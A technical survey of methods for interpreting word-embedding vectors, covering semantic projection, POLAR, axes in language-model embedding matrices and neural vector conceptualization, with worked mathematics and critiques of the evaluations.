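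The median correlation between Grand and colleagues' GloVe scores and the average ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 pairings had correlations above 0.5. The highest was 0.94, for the gender of first names, and the lowest was −0.15, for the cost of cities. Noise in the ratings explains little of the disagreement, because ratings from two halves of the raters agreed with a median reliability of 0.94. For a typical pairing, the axis put 65 per cent of all pairs of words in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Extreme words such as "whale" and "mouse" accounted for only part of the agreement. In the 32 pairings with significant results, removing the ten most extreme words lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Using word2vec instead of GloVe lowered the median over all pairings to 0.33.

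Both ends of the axis are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected the words onto "large", "big" and "huge" alone, or onto the other end alone, the median correlation dropped to 0.06. The algebra suggests why. Any two vectors can be written as their average s plus or minus half their difference d:

big = s + d, small = s − d

w · big = w · s + w · d

w · (big − small) = 2 (w · d)

The average s reflects the contexts that "big" and "small" share, which are many because the two adjectives can usually replace each other in a sentence. A word's dot product with s indicates how well the word fits those contexts, not how big the thing it names is. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "big" removes s.

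A single pair of opposites gives an unreliable axis. On average, each of the nine axes for a property made an angle of 57 degrees with the mean of the other eight. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) reports errors that remain even after averaging. On the size axis, "bee" and "ant" come out too big, and on the wealth axis, "tights" and "stockings" come out too rich.

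Erk and Apidianaki correct such an axis with human ratings. They look for the direction f that minimises

Σ (w · f − c·y − b)²

where the sum runs over the rated words, y is a word's rating, and c and b are constants that convert ratings into positions on the axis. With about 50 rated words and 300 numbers to choose for f, many directions will fit the ratings almost perfectly, including ones that work badly for other words. The original opposites help to choose among them. One version of the method adds "small" and "large" to the data with ratings beyond the most extreme human ones, and another adds a penalty that grows with the angle between f and the axes from the pairs. Tested on words left out of the fitting, the corrected axes did markedly better, particularly where the original axis had done badly.

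When semantic projection fails, the chosen opposites may define the wrong line, and another line in the same space may do better. We therefore cannot conclude from the correlation of −0.15 for the cost of cities that GloVe lacks this information, or that only a non-linear map could extract it. However, the corrected axis needs ratings, whereas Grand and colleagues used theirs only to check the results.

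### POLAR

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, describe each word by its position on many axes at once. They took 1,468 pairs of opposites from existing datasets and drew one axis per pair, so they did not have the benefit of averaging. The axes are the rows of a matrix A with 300 columns. If w is a word's original vector and e its list of positions, POLAR requires

Aᵀe = w, and therefore e = (Aᵀ)⁺w

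where ⁺ stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which takes the place of the ordinary inverse when a matrix is not square. In words, e gives the amounts of the axes that one has to add up to obtain w.

These amounts differ from the dot products of semantic projection unless the axes are at right angles. Suppose the axis from "cruel" to "kind" is (1, 0), the axis from "hard" to "soft" is (0.8, 0.6), and a word has the vector (0, 1). Its dot product with the kindness axis is 0, so the word is neutral under semantic projection. However, building (0, 1) from the two axes requires 1.67 times the softness axis, which adds 1.33 units along the kindness axis that must then be subtracted. The word's POLAR coordinate for kindness is thus −1.33, which a reader would take to mean "cruel". Without the softness axis the coordinate would be 0, so a POLAR score depends on which other pairs are in the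 list.

The same cancellation causes a numerical failure. If the second axis were (1, 0.01), almost parallel to the first, the coordinates of (0, 1) would be −100 and 100, and a slight change in the word's vector could change them considerably. The problem is worst when the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions, because only one set of coordinates then produces each vector, however large those coordinates must be. With far fewer axes, near-coincidences are less likely, and the pseudo-inverse gives the closest vector that the axes can build. With far more, many sets of coordinates produce the same vector, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest set. Mathew and colleagues call the coordinates meaningless and unreliable when the number of axes is near 300, and they omit that region from their plots.

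With all 1,468 axes, classifiers did about as well on POLAR vectors as on the originals. For word2vec, for example, accuracy changed from 81.6 to 82.1 per cent on sentiment and from 94.7 to 92.2 per cent on telling baseball articles from hockey articles. This is expected, because as long as the axes span the space, one can compute the original vector exactly from the new one using Aᵀe = w. Good accuracy therefore shows that the new vectors keep the information in the originals, but not that the axes are labelled correctly.

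Mathew and colleagues also tested the labels more directly, with human judges. For each of 100 random words, they took the five axes with the largest absolute POLAR values and mixed them with five random axes from the lower half of the ranking. Three judges each picked the five axes that best characterised the word. The table gives the probability that the judges' favourite axes were all among POLAR's five.

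| Number of favourites considered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 0.876 | 0.667 | 0.420 | 0.222 | 0.086 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

The judges shared only 2.4 of their five choices on average, so the low figures on the right of the table partly reflect their disagreement. But the test was also easy because it contrasted the top of the ranking with the bottom half, so it cannot show that POLAR's five are the best of the 1,468. Judges also decided only whether a pair such as "mobile–stationary" was relevant to a word, not which end the word belonged to, so an answer would have counted as correct even if POLAR had placed a phone at the stationary end.

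Individual profiles are uneven. "Mobile–stationary" is indeed at the top for "phone", but "fix–science" comes second. For "unlock", the judges preferred "fee–freebie" and "power–weakness", neither of which was among POLAR's five. Those five included "foolish–intelligent" and "curve–square". Mathew and colleagues blame the text behind the embedding. The single-pair axes and the dependence on other pairs seem at least as likely to be responsible. (A later version, SensePOLAR, extends the method to words in context.)

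### Axes in the embedding matrices of language models

A large language model also begins with a table of vectors, its embedding matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word). These rows are the closest counterpart to word2vec or GloVe vectors in a modern system, because a token has the same row in every sentence. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, drew axes between opposites in the matrices of three openly available model families, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

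They built 28 axes, such as "kind–cruel" and "foolish–wise", each from ten pairs of opposites. They scaled each pair's difference vector to length 1 before averaging, so that no pair would dominate, and scored a word by its cosine with the axis. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Of the survey's 360 words, 301 were single tokens in the models and could be used in the comparison.

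In Gemma 3, correlations between cosines and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. They were moderately lower in the other two families. GloVe's results in semantic projection ranged from −0.15 to 0.94. This difference is not evidence that language models have better axes, because the survey mixed words as different as "fraud" and "peace", which are easier to place on a scale from bad to good than 50 cities are on a scale of cost.

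The axes also overlap in much the same way as human judgments. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind. In the embedding matrix of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of axes have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These axes are far from parallel, but two random directions in a space of more than 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Across all pairs, the cosine between two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between the two scales in the survey. Grand and colleagues had described their own axes as effectively at right angles because the average cosine between different properties was 0.095, but such an average can hide considerable overlap between particular pairs.

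The 28 scores overlap, so they give a reader much less than 28 separate pieces of information about a word. The top three combinations of axes accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the Gemma scores, whereas three of 28 unrelated axes would account for about 11 per cent. The first combination ran roughly from bad to good, as in the survey, so a word's high scores on several favourable axes may largely reflect one general impression counted several times.

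One could try to remove the overlap by whitening, a linear transformation after which the token vectors vary equally in all directions. Kozlowski and colleagues tried this and found that the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap reflects how people use these concepts and is not noise. The result is also a reason for caution about POLAR. Apart from scaling to unit length, whitening replaces the dot product of an axis a and a word w by

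a · Σ⁻¹w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the tokens. If the axes outnumber the dimensions and span the space, POLAR's coordinate is a · (AᵀA)⁻¹w, which has the same form with a matrix computed from the axes in place of Σ. Whether this also lowers agreement with people is unknown, since Mathew and colleagues did not compare their coordinates with plain dot products.

The overlap also affects what the models do. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one axis by 35 per cent of its length and prompted the model to choose between the opposites of another axis. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". This side effect grew with the cosine between the two axes and reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure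 of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same relation when they moved vectors in the middle layers of Llama models. In those layers, correlations between projections and human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8.

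## Neural vector conceptualization: a non-linear map from the original space

Neural vector conceptualization (NVC) scores existing word vectors with a trained network. The network can use patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as the narrow spread of the car words in GloVe's dimension 133. Schwarzenberg and colleagues presented NVC at a workshop in June 2019 as a proof of concept, using one embedding, one source of labels and one network.

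The labels came from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a very large collection of statements, such as "a cat is an animal", gathered automatically from the web. Several of NVC's strengths and weaknesses probably result from these labels.

### Categories gathered from the web

The Microsoft Concept Graph grew out of the Probase research project. *Probase* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that searched 1.68 billion web pages for phrases that fit a few fixed patterns, for example "domestic animals such as cats". From this phrase it took the pair (cat, domestic animal), called an isA relation because a cat is a domestic animal. It also counted how often it found each pair.

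The patterns can be ambiguous. Going by grammar alone, "animals other than dogs such as cats" might mean that cats are dogs. The program skips such a sentence at first and returns to it on a later pass. By then it has found far more sentences in which cats are animals than in which cats are dogs, so it classifies cats as animals.

This produced 2.7 million concepts, compared with about 25,000 in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8 per cent, so about one pair in 14 is wrong. They kept vague concepts such as "large company" and "beautiful city" because people use them. They use the counts to measure how firmly an instance belongs to a concept. Microsoft released the graph to the public in 2016, according to Ji, Wang and colleagues in *Microsoft Concept Graph*. Schwarzenberg and colleagues give its size as 5.38 million concepts, 12.5 million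 instances and 85.1 million isA relations.

### Scoring how well an instance represents a concept

A wood frog can be described as an animal, a frog, or something much narrower. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued in 1976 that people prefer one level of such a hierarchy, the basic level, which here is "frog". Microsoft's *Conceptualization* explains the idea with the company's own name. "Software company" is a more useful description of Microsoft than "company" or "largest OS vendor" because it groups Microsoft with similar firms such as Oracle and Adobe. "Company" also covers McDonald's and BMW, which have little in common with Microsoft, and "largest OS vendor" covers only Microsoft.

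Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *How to Make a Semantic Network Probabilistic*, look for this level with two probabilities. Let n(i, c) be the number of times the program found instance i under concept c, n(i) the total for the instance over all concepts, and n(c) the total for the concept over all instances. Then

P(c|i) = n(i, c) / n(i)

P(i|c) = n(i, c) / n(c)

The first is high for general concepts, because writers often use them. The second is high for very specific concepts, because they have few other instances. The representativeness score multiplies the two:

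rep(i, c) = P(c|i) · P(i|c)

"Chicken" occurs 7,084 times in the graph and "robin" 537 times, but "chicken" appears as a bird only 130 times and "robin" 279 times. If 7,084 and 537 are the totals n(i), the score makes "robin" about 61 times as representative of "bird" as "chicken".

To see why the product favours the middle of a hierarchy, write P(i, c) for the share of all pairs in the graph that consist of i and c. Since P(c|i) = P(i, c) / P(i) and P(i|c) = P(i, c) / P(c), it follows that

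rep(i, c) = P(i, c)² / (P(i) P(c))

log rep(i, c) = log [ P(i, c) / (P(i) P(c)) ] + log P(i, c)

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often an instance and a concept occur together than if they were independent. PMI favours rare concepts, while the second term favours frequent pairs and therefore general concepts.

The table gives invented counts for "wood frog" in a graph with a million pairs. "Wood frog" occurs 100 times, including nine times under other concepts. The logarithms are natural.

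| Concept | n(i, c) | n(c) | P(c given i) | P(i given c) | PMI | log P(i, c) | log rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 50 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.6 | −9.9 | −8.3 |
| frog | 40 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 6.7 | −10.1 | −3.4 |
| freeze-tolerant woodland frog | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 9.2 | −13.8 | −4.6 |

"Animal" has the highest pair frequency and the rare phrase has the highest PMI, but "frog" has the highest sum. Its lead over the rare phrase is not very secure. If the phrase appeared four times on web pages, always for the wood frog, its rep would be 0.04, above the 0.032 of "frog".

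Real rankings also mix sensible and accidental concepts. For "jewelry", the top concept is "item" by P(c|i) and "typically female asset" by P(i|c), while rep gives "valuable", "valuable item" and "accessory". But for "car", rep ranks "purchase" first, followed by "vehicle" and "noncash payment".

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 26 instances from frequent search queries and graded 1,683 instance-concept pairs by hand. With the raw counts, rep placed more good concepts in the top two, five and ten than any rival measure. P(i|c) did better at most list lengths once they added a small, tuned constant to the counts. They graded concepts by whether they judged them too general or too specific, whereas psychologists identify the basic level by how fast and accurately people categorise things.

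### From scores to training labels

Schwarzenberg and colleagues kept every concept that has at least 100 instances with a rep value of −10 or more. Rep is a product of two probabilities and cannot be negative, so the threshold must refer to its logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the threshold corresponds to a rep of about 1 in 22,000. Only 637 of the 5.38 million concepts passed, with an average of 184 instances each. The low number is unsurprising, because the average concept in the graph has only about 16 instances, whatever their rep values.

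Basic-level theory justifies the score, but the threshold does not restrict the labels to the basic level. In the invented example, "animal", "frog" and the rare phrase all score above −10. Requiring 100 instances would remove the rare phrase, but "wood frog" could still be labeled both "animal" and "frog".

The threshold also makes a label depend on how common a word is. Since n(i, c) equals P(c|i) times n(i), one can rewrite the score as

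rep(i, c) = P(c|i)² · n(i) / n(c)

Suppose a rarer frog occurs only ten times in the graph, five of them as an animal. Web pages call it an animal half the time, the same as the wood frog. But its rep for "animal" is 25 / (10 × 100,000), whose logarithm is −10.6, so the training data count it as a non-animal. The network would then have to distinguish the two frogs by their frequency, and Densifier's weak results on frequency suggest that word vectors contain relatively little information about it. The effect is greatest for large concepts, because n(c) is in the denominator.

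Schwarzenberg and colleagues report 524 negative samples for every positive one, which gives the number of labels per word. If the average training word has k of the 637 labels, it lacks 637 − k, and

(637 − k) / k = 524

k = 637 / 525 ≈ 1.21

If every training word has at least one label, at most 21 per cent of them have more than one. Yet the paper motivates its design with words that belong to several concepts, such as "chair", which should activate both "seat" and "furniture". For most words, the model is trained to give a high score to one concept and low scores to the other 636, including any that apply to the word but fell below the threshold.

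### The network and its loss

The input is a word2vec vector. The software *Neural Vector Conceptualization (NVC)* (Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, 2019) uses Google's 300-dimensional vectors, trained on news articles. The graph comes from different texts, so Schwarzenberg et al. sometimes had to change the form of an instance to find it in word2vec's vocabulary.

Neural vector conceptualization uses a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. Networks designed for sequences do not suit a single vector. Convolutional networks, which image software uses to detect patterns in neighbouring pixels, have no advantage either, because the position of numbers next to each other in a word vector has no meaning. A convolution wide enough to cover the whole vector is the same as a fully connected layer.

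The network has three layers. If the output counts as the third, the scores for a vector x are

h = φ(Ax + a)

h′ = φ(Bh + b)

yⱼ = σ(vⱼ · h′ + dⱼ), for each concept j

where φ is a non-linear function that the network applies to each number separately, σ is the function from skip-gram's objective, with values from 0 to 1, and A, B, a, b, vⱼ and dⱼ are the numbers that training adjusts. The paper does not specify φ or the sizes of the hidden layers. The outputs are independent in the sense that they need not add up to 1, so "chair" can score 0.9 on both "furniture" and "seat".

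The map's relevant non-linearity comes from its hidden layers. Without them, each score would be σ(vⱼ · x + dⱼ), an ordinary logistic regression. Although σ is itself non-linear, the scores would rank words for a concept in the same order as the weighted sum inside σ.

The usual loss for independent outputs is binary cross-entropy, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question. With tⱼ equal to 1 if the word has label j and 0 otherwise, it is

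−Σ [ tⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ) ]

Schwarzenberg and colleagues name categorical cross-entropy, −Σ tⱼ log pⱼ, as their loss. It is meant for tasks with exactly one right answer and assumes that the values pⱼ add up to 1. If the outputs yⱼ are used directly as pⱼ, the loss leaves out every concept that the word lacks, and the network could reduce it to zero by giving all 637 concepts a score of 1. This probably did not happen, because many scores in the published profiles are close to 0. Common software libraries avoid the problem by first dividing each output by the sum of all outputs.

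After this division, only the ratios between the outputs affect the loss. Take a word with one label and just two concepts to choose from. The outputs 0.8 and 0.2 give the same loss as 0.08 and 0.02, because both pairs become 0.8 and 0.2 when divided by their sum. Training would then have little reason to prefer one overall level of activation over another, and a score of 0.5 would have no fixed meaning. (The paper may also have used binary cross-entropy and misnamed it.)

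### Results on words outside the training data

Schwarzenberg and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the data for testing. They assigned a word to a concept if its score for that concept reached 0.5. Precision is the share of these assignments that match the labels, recall is the share of the labels that the network found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The first row below shows the average over all 637 concepts, with more weight on those with more test labels.

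| Concept | Test labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all concepts | 9,766 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| province | 36 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| choreographer | 16 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| island | 64 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| artist | 70 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| dish | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| legend | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| location | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salad | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A recall of 0.16 means that the network found about 1,560 of the 9,766 labels. This is poor for a method meant to show people which concepts a vector expresses, but far better than chance. With one positive for every 524 negatives, randomly assigned labels would be correct about 0.2 per cent of the time.

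Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that the network does well on concepts with fairly clear boundaries, such as "province" and "choreographer", and poorly on concepts that are open to interpretation, such as "location" and "legend". They admit that they cannot explain some of the other failures, including "dish", "meal", "delicacy" and "salad", which all have an F1 of 0. Vagueness does not seem to explain these, since "salad" is surely no vaguer than "artist".

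They selected the concepts in the table to make this point, so the table doesn't show whether sharpness predicts performance across all 637 concepts. Wang and colleagues had already proposed a measure that would help to test this if it were compared with F1 for every concept. It is the average distance between a concept's instances, based on the other concepts those instances belong to, and is 0.05 for "country" and 0.90 for "item". However, it also rates clear but diverse concepts such as "restaurant" as vague.

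Competition between similar concepts could explain the food results better. Suppose the network correctly identifies "paella" as food, but the graph usually gives such words only one of the labels "dish", "meal" and "delicacy", almost at random. The best prediction is then a score of about a third for each label. None reaches 0.5, so all three concepts get a recall of 0 despite the correct classification as food. The paper doesn't report a ranking measure, such as how often the correct label is among a word's ten highest scores, which would distinguish this from real failure.

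### The profiles of "listening" and other words

Schwarzenberg and colleagues compare NVC with cosine similarity on single words. The baseline score of a word for "music" is the cosine between the word's vector and the vector for "music". Their main example is "listening", which the network did not see in training. These are its ten highest-scoring concepts under each method.

| Method | Ten highest concepts for "listening" |
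|---|---|
| NVC | sound, song, track, verb, comment, stimulus, record, musical instrument, apps, tune |
| Cosine similarity | sound, song, music, band, musician, speaker, album, tune, folk, phone |

In the plotted profiles, NVC scores most concepts close to zero, with clear peaks for a few, whereas the cosine similarities range from about −0.2 to 0.5 with no obvious gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts. Schwarzenberg and colleagues compare the top 25 concepts from each method and judge NVC's to be more fitting overall. The cosine list includes "personality", "filling" and "great", which NVC rates low. NVC also rates "speaker" and "phone" low, though the researchers concede that these two concepts were reasonable.

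This is the researchers' own judgment of one word, and it depends on what a good profile should contain. Listening is related to musicians and phones but is neither, so a reader who wants isA relations should reject both concepts. By that standard, NVC's list is only slightly better. "Verb" is defensible if it describes the word, but listening is not a musical instrument or an app.

Three more profiles show a similar mixture.

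- For "mafioso", the ten highest concepts include "villain", "suspect" and "character", but also "song", "band" and "label".
- "Jealousy", with a capital letter, yields "feeling" and "emotion" together with "song", "band" and "novel", which would make sense for a title.
- "Berlin" gets "city" and "municipality" but also "museum", "airport" and "university", none of which it is.

The profiles differ greatly in height. The axis for "Berlin" runs up to 1, but those for "listening" and "mafioso" end at about 0.16 and 0.08. At the 0.5 cut-off used for the table of results, NVC assigns no concept to "listening", "mafioso" or "Jealousy". Schwarzenberg and colleagues notice this for "listening" and say that 0.5 may be the wrong cut-off, so the recall of 0.16 probably understates what the network learned. But they propose no other cut-off, and a reader of a new profile has no rule for deciding which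 peaks to trust.

### Entropy as a sign of quality

The paper's abstract claims that NVC produces "considerably less entropic concept activation profiles" than cosine similarity. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over several options. If pⱼ is concept j's share of all the activation in a profile, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

It is 0 if one concept has all the activation and log₂ 637, about 9.3, if all 637 concepts have the same amount.

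Schwarzenberg and colleagues do not report any values of H. Their evidence consists of plots, above all the one for "listening", which shows the difference clearly. To calculate H for the cosines, they would have had to decide how to handle negative values, because a share cannot be negative. Setting them to zero, adding a constant to all cosines or applying an exponential function would each give a different entropy. Since they published the trained network, other researchers could measure the entropy over the whole test set.

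Even a measured difference in entropy would be weak evidence of quality. Suppose a word has cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with three concepts. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, with an entropy of 1.35 bits. If each cosine is first multiplied by 20 and exponentiated, the shares become 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the entropy falls to 0.13 bits. The second profile looks more decisive, but it ranks the concepts in the same order and adds no information about the word.

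A profile can also have low entropy and be wrong. For example, a program that gave every word a score of 1 for "song" and 0 for everything else would have the lowest possible entropy. If a word belongs equally to four of the concepts, the correct profile has a fairly high entropy of 2 bits, and a method that picked only one of the four would lower the entropy by leaving out three correct answers. NVC's training data push it toward choosing few concepts, since the average word has only 1.21 labels.

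Precision and recall would be better criteria, but Schwarzenberg and colleagues report them only for NVC. They could have ranked the concepts for each test word by cosine and by NVC score, then checked which ranking placed the labels higher. Without this comparison, the labelled data do not show that NVC beats even the simple baseline.

### Between "listening" and "speaking"

Schwarzenberg and colleagues built NVC partly to interpret vectors that don't belong to any word. So they took points on the straight line between the vectors for "listening" and "speaking" and plotted the scores of five selected concepts along it. The scores change steadily from one word to the other, without oscillating.

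This is mildly reassuring, because training controls a network's output only at the training words, and a flexible network could behave erratically between them. However, a single path and five selected concepts cannot rule out erratic behavior elsewhere, and the points between words have no correct scores to compare with the network's.

A linear map passes the same test automatically. If u and v are two word vectors and s is a weighted sum plus a constant, then at a fraction t of the way from u to v

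s((1 − t)u + tv) = (1 − t) s(u) + t s(v)

The linear score changes at a constant rate along the straight line from u to v. Applying σ would make the rate vary, but the score could not switch between rising and falling. A linear map and cosine similarity can also score vectors that don't correspond to a word, although cosine similarity is undefined for the zero vector. Scoring such vectors therefore distinguishes NVC from looking up the nearest word, but gives it no advantage over a linear score.

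Vectors from another language are a more practical case. Raithel and Schwarzenberg (2019), in *Crosslingual Neural Vector Conceptualization*, applied NVC to English and Chinese embeddings that other researchers had aligned so that words with the same meaning have similar vectors. They kept the same concept filter and tested on Chinese translations of the English test words. This approach can score words in a language that has no concept graph of its own, if the alignment is good.

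### Separating supervision from non-linearity

NVC differs from the cosine baseline in two respects at once. It has hidden layers, and it learned from roughly 100,000 labelled words. Cosine similarity used no labels at all, and it is essentially linear. For a word vector x and the vector c of a concept's name,

cos(x, c) = (x / |x|) · (c / |c|)

Once x has length 1, this is a weighted sum of its components, with the components of c / |c| as the weights. Dividing by |x| multiplies all 637 scores of a word by the same factor, so their order and proportions stay the same.

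The weights, however, come from a single word, the concept's name. "Filling" has uses besides naming a category of food, and its vector reflects all of them. The linear methods used more words. Şenel and colleagues computed weights from dozens of category members and Grand and colleagues from several pairs of opposites, so a concept's name is a rather weak way to define it. Cosine similarity shows how close two words are in the embedding, but other linear maps can define a concept better.

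The missing comparison is a logistic regression for each concept, trained on the same words and labels. It would use the formula σ(vⱼ · x + dⱼ) from above, with 300 weights and a constant per concept. It could also show many of the differences that Schwarzenberg and colleagues attribute to NVC. For example, they point out that the baseline cannot give a low score to a concept whose name has a vector close to the input, or a high score to one whose name is far away. A logistic regression can do both, because it learns its weights from the labels, and they need not resemble the name's vector. It would also learn to keep most scores low, since every concept is absent for nearly all training words. Even without a hidden layer, its profiles would probably look much less entropic than the cosine profiles.

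Schwarzenberg and colleagues also justify using a network on the grounds that NVC, as a neural network itself, arguably interprets vectors in much the same way as other neural language software. This is plausible with regard to which patterns a network can pick up. But a translation system learns to use whatever helps translation, whereas NVC learns to reproduce the Microsoft Concept Graph. The paper does not compare NVC's interpretations with the inner workings of any other system.

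The hidden layers may still help. Some of the 637 concepts may have instances in several separate regions of the space, or in a region that a weighted sum cannot separate from the rest, and NVC could recognise these concepts where a logistic regression could not. The paper reports results only for the network on these 637 concepts, though researchers have since compared trained linear and non-linear classifiers on other sets of concepts.

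## Which concepts a linear score can represent

NVC's hidden layers may recognise concepts that a logistic regression would miss, depending on where each concept's words lie. We can use geometry to determine whether a weighted sum can pick out the right words in any given arrangement, but we have to examine real embeddings to find out which arrangements occur. Word2vec's training rule gives some reason to expect simple ones.

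### Points between two members

To turn a linear score into a yes-or-no answer, one chooses a threshold and counts every word whose score reaches it as a member of the concept. In two dimensions, the members are all the words on one side of a straight line. In 300 dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface, and each side of it is called a half-space.

A linear score s divides the space into two convex half-spaces, meaning that each contains every point between any two of its points. Since s changes at a constant rate along a straight line, between two members it never falls below the lower of their scores, so every point between them is also a member. Likewise, every point between two non-members is a non-member.

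Now suppose that a concept's words form two clusters, one around (2, 0) and one around (−2, 0), and that unrelated words lie around (0, 0). The origin is halfway between the two centres, so

s(0, 0) = ½ s(2, 0) + ½ s(−2, 0)

If both centres reach the threshold, so does the origin, whatever the weights. But if the second cluster lies around (0, 2) instead, the score x + y − 1 works. It is 1 at both centres and −1 at the origin, and it puts every word within 0.7 of its cluster's centre on the correct side.

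The concept has two separate clusters in both cases, so a scattered concept is not necessarily beyond a linear score. The first case fails because outsiders lie between the clusters, and this becomes easier to avoid as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the vocabulary forms k tight clusters with centres m₁ to mₖ. We want weights a and a constant b such that

a · mⱼ + b = 1 for clusters in the concept, and −1 for the others

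These k equations have 301 unknowns in 300 dimensions, so with up to 301 clusters a solution exists for any choice of clusters, unless some centre lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through some of the others. In the failed example, one centre, the origin, lies on the line through the other two. The verbs and ingredients in Şenel and colleagues' "cooking" category, such as "bake" and "dough", probably form separate clusters, but one weighted sum may well cover both.

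The same freedom lets a linear score fit even random labels if there are few enough words. It also helps less when the centres nearly lie on a line. If the two clusters are centred at (2, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), the best boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.1, which misclassifies any word more than 0.1 vertically from its centre towards that line.

### Bands and unequal spreads

Some concepts occupy the middle of a range. Lukewarm things lie between cold and hot ones, and the car words in GloVe's dimension 133 keep to a narrow band of values. Two hidden units are enough to detect such a band. Let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the function of a common type of unit called a ReLU. The sum

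r(x − 1) + r(−x − 1)

is 0 for every x between −1 and 1, and rises on both sides to reach 1 at x = 2 and x = −2. It therefore separates the two clusters at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) from the words at the origin. Subtracting it from 1 gives the band detector, which is 1 between −1 and 1 and falls to 0 at −2 and 2. A single ReLU unit could do neither job because, like a SPINE unit, it never changes direction. Since x can itself be a weighted sum of 300 numbers, two such units can detect a band in any direction.

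A linear score can sometimes find the middle of a range too, if the words lie along a curve. For example, if each word has the coordinates (x, x²), the words with x between −1 and 1 are those whose second coordinate is at most 1.

Concepts can also differ from the rest of the vocabulary in how widely their values vary. Suppose that the members' values in one dimension follow a normal distribution with mean μp and standard deviation σp, and the other words' values one with μq and σq. The logarithm of how much more common a value x is among members than among others is

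ln(σq / σp) + (x − μq)² / (2σq²) − (x − μp)² / (2σp²)

If the two spreads are equal, the x² terms cancel and the rest is linear in x, so no rule can do better than a threshold on a linear score. If the spreads differ, the x² terms remain and the best boundary is quadratic.

In one example, a concept has equally many members and outsiders, and both groups' values on a dimension have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for members and 2 for outsiders. The best rule accepts values between −1.36 and 1.36 and classifies 66 per cent of the words correctly, while the best single threshold classifies 58 per cent correctly. With ten independent dimensions of this kind, the best quadratic rule accepts words close enough to the origin and classifies 93 per cent correctly. The best linear rule stays at 58 per cent, because every weighted sum of the ten values still has mean 0 for both groups and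 twice the standard deviation for outsiders.

This example is extreme, since the means of real concepts usually also differ from those of other words. Small differences in means add up across dimensions. If the means of two groups with equal spreads differ by half a standard deviation in each of 300 independent dimensions, they differ by 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7 standard deviations, along the best direction. A linear score would then separate the groups with almost no mistakes. Real dimensions are not independent and many of the differences are smaller, but a linear score can still be good enough for a concept whose ideal boundary is curved.

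### Words with several senses

An embedding gives "bank" one vector for both the institution and the side of a river. Suppose this vector is an average of two sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If α is the share of the money sense, then

s(bank) = α s(money sense) + (1 − α) s(river sense)

Suppose the threshold is 0, and the score for "financial institution" is 3 for the money sense of "bank" and −2 for the river sense. "Bank" then passes if the money sense makes up more than 40 per cent of its uses. If the scores for "landform" are reversed, "bank" passes for that concept when the river sense makes up more than 40 per cent. A word with two about equally common senses can therefore pass for both concepts, but the profile omits the concept for a rare sense.

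Convexity also has an advantage for ambiguous words. If neither sense of a word reaches the threshold for a concept, their average cannot reach it either, so a linear score never gives the word a concept that belongs to none of its senses. A non-linear score can make this error. For example, if one sense lies at −2 on the temperature scale and another at 2, the band detector classifies the word as lukewarm. A non-linear score can also miss a concept that both senses belong to. The two-unit score that recognises the clusters at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) gives 0 to a word with one sense in each cluster.

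### Why word2vec vectors add up

Word2vec's training rule favours a particular linear arrangement. Consider one word vector w and one neighbour vector c, and write z for their dot product. If the pair occurs N times in the text and comes up M times among the random draws, its contribution to the quantity that training maximises is

N log σ(z) + M log σ(−z)

This is largest when N σ(−z) = M σ(z). Since σ(z) / σ(−z) = eᶻ, the solution is z = log(N / M). If the program makes k random draws per observed pair and draws words in proportion to their frequency, M is k times the number of co-occurrences one would expect if the two words were independent. So

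w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where the PMI is now that of a word and a neighbour, not of an instance and a concept. Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and 300 are too few for a large vocabulary.

PMI(w, c) also equals the logarithm of p(c|w) / p(c), where p(c|w) is the probability of finding c near w. When one subtracts one word vector from another, p(c) and k drop out:

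c · (king − queen) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ]

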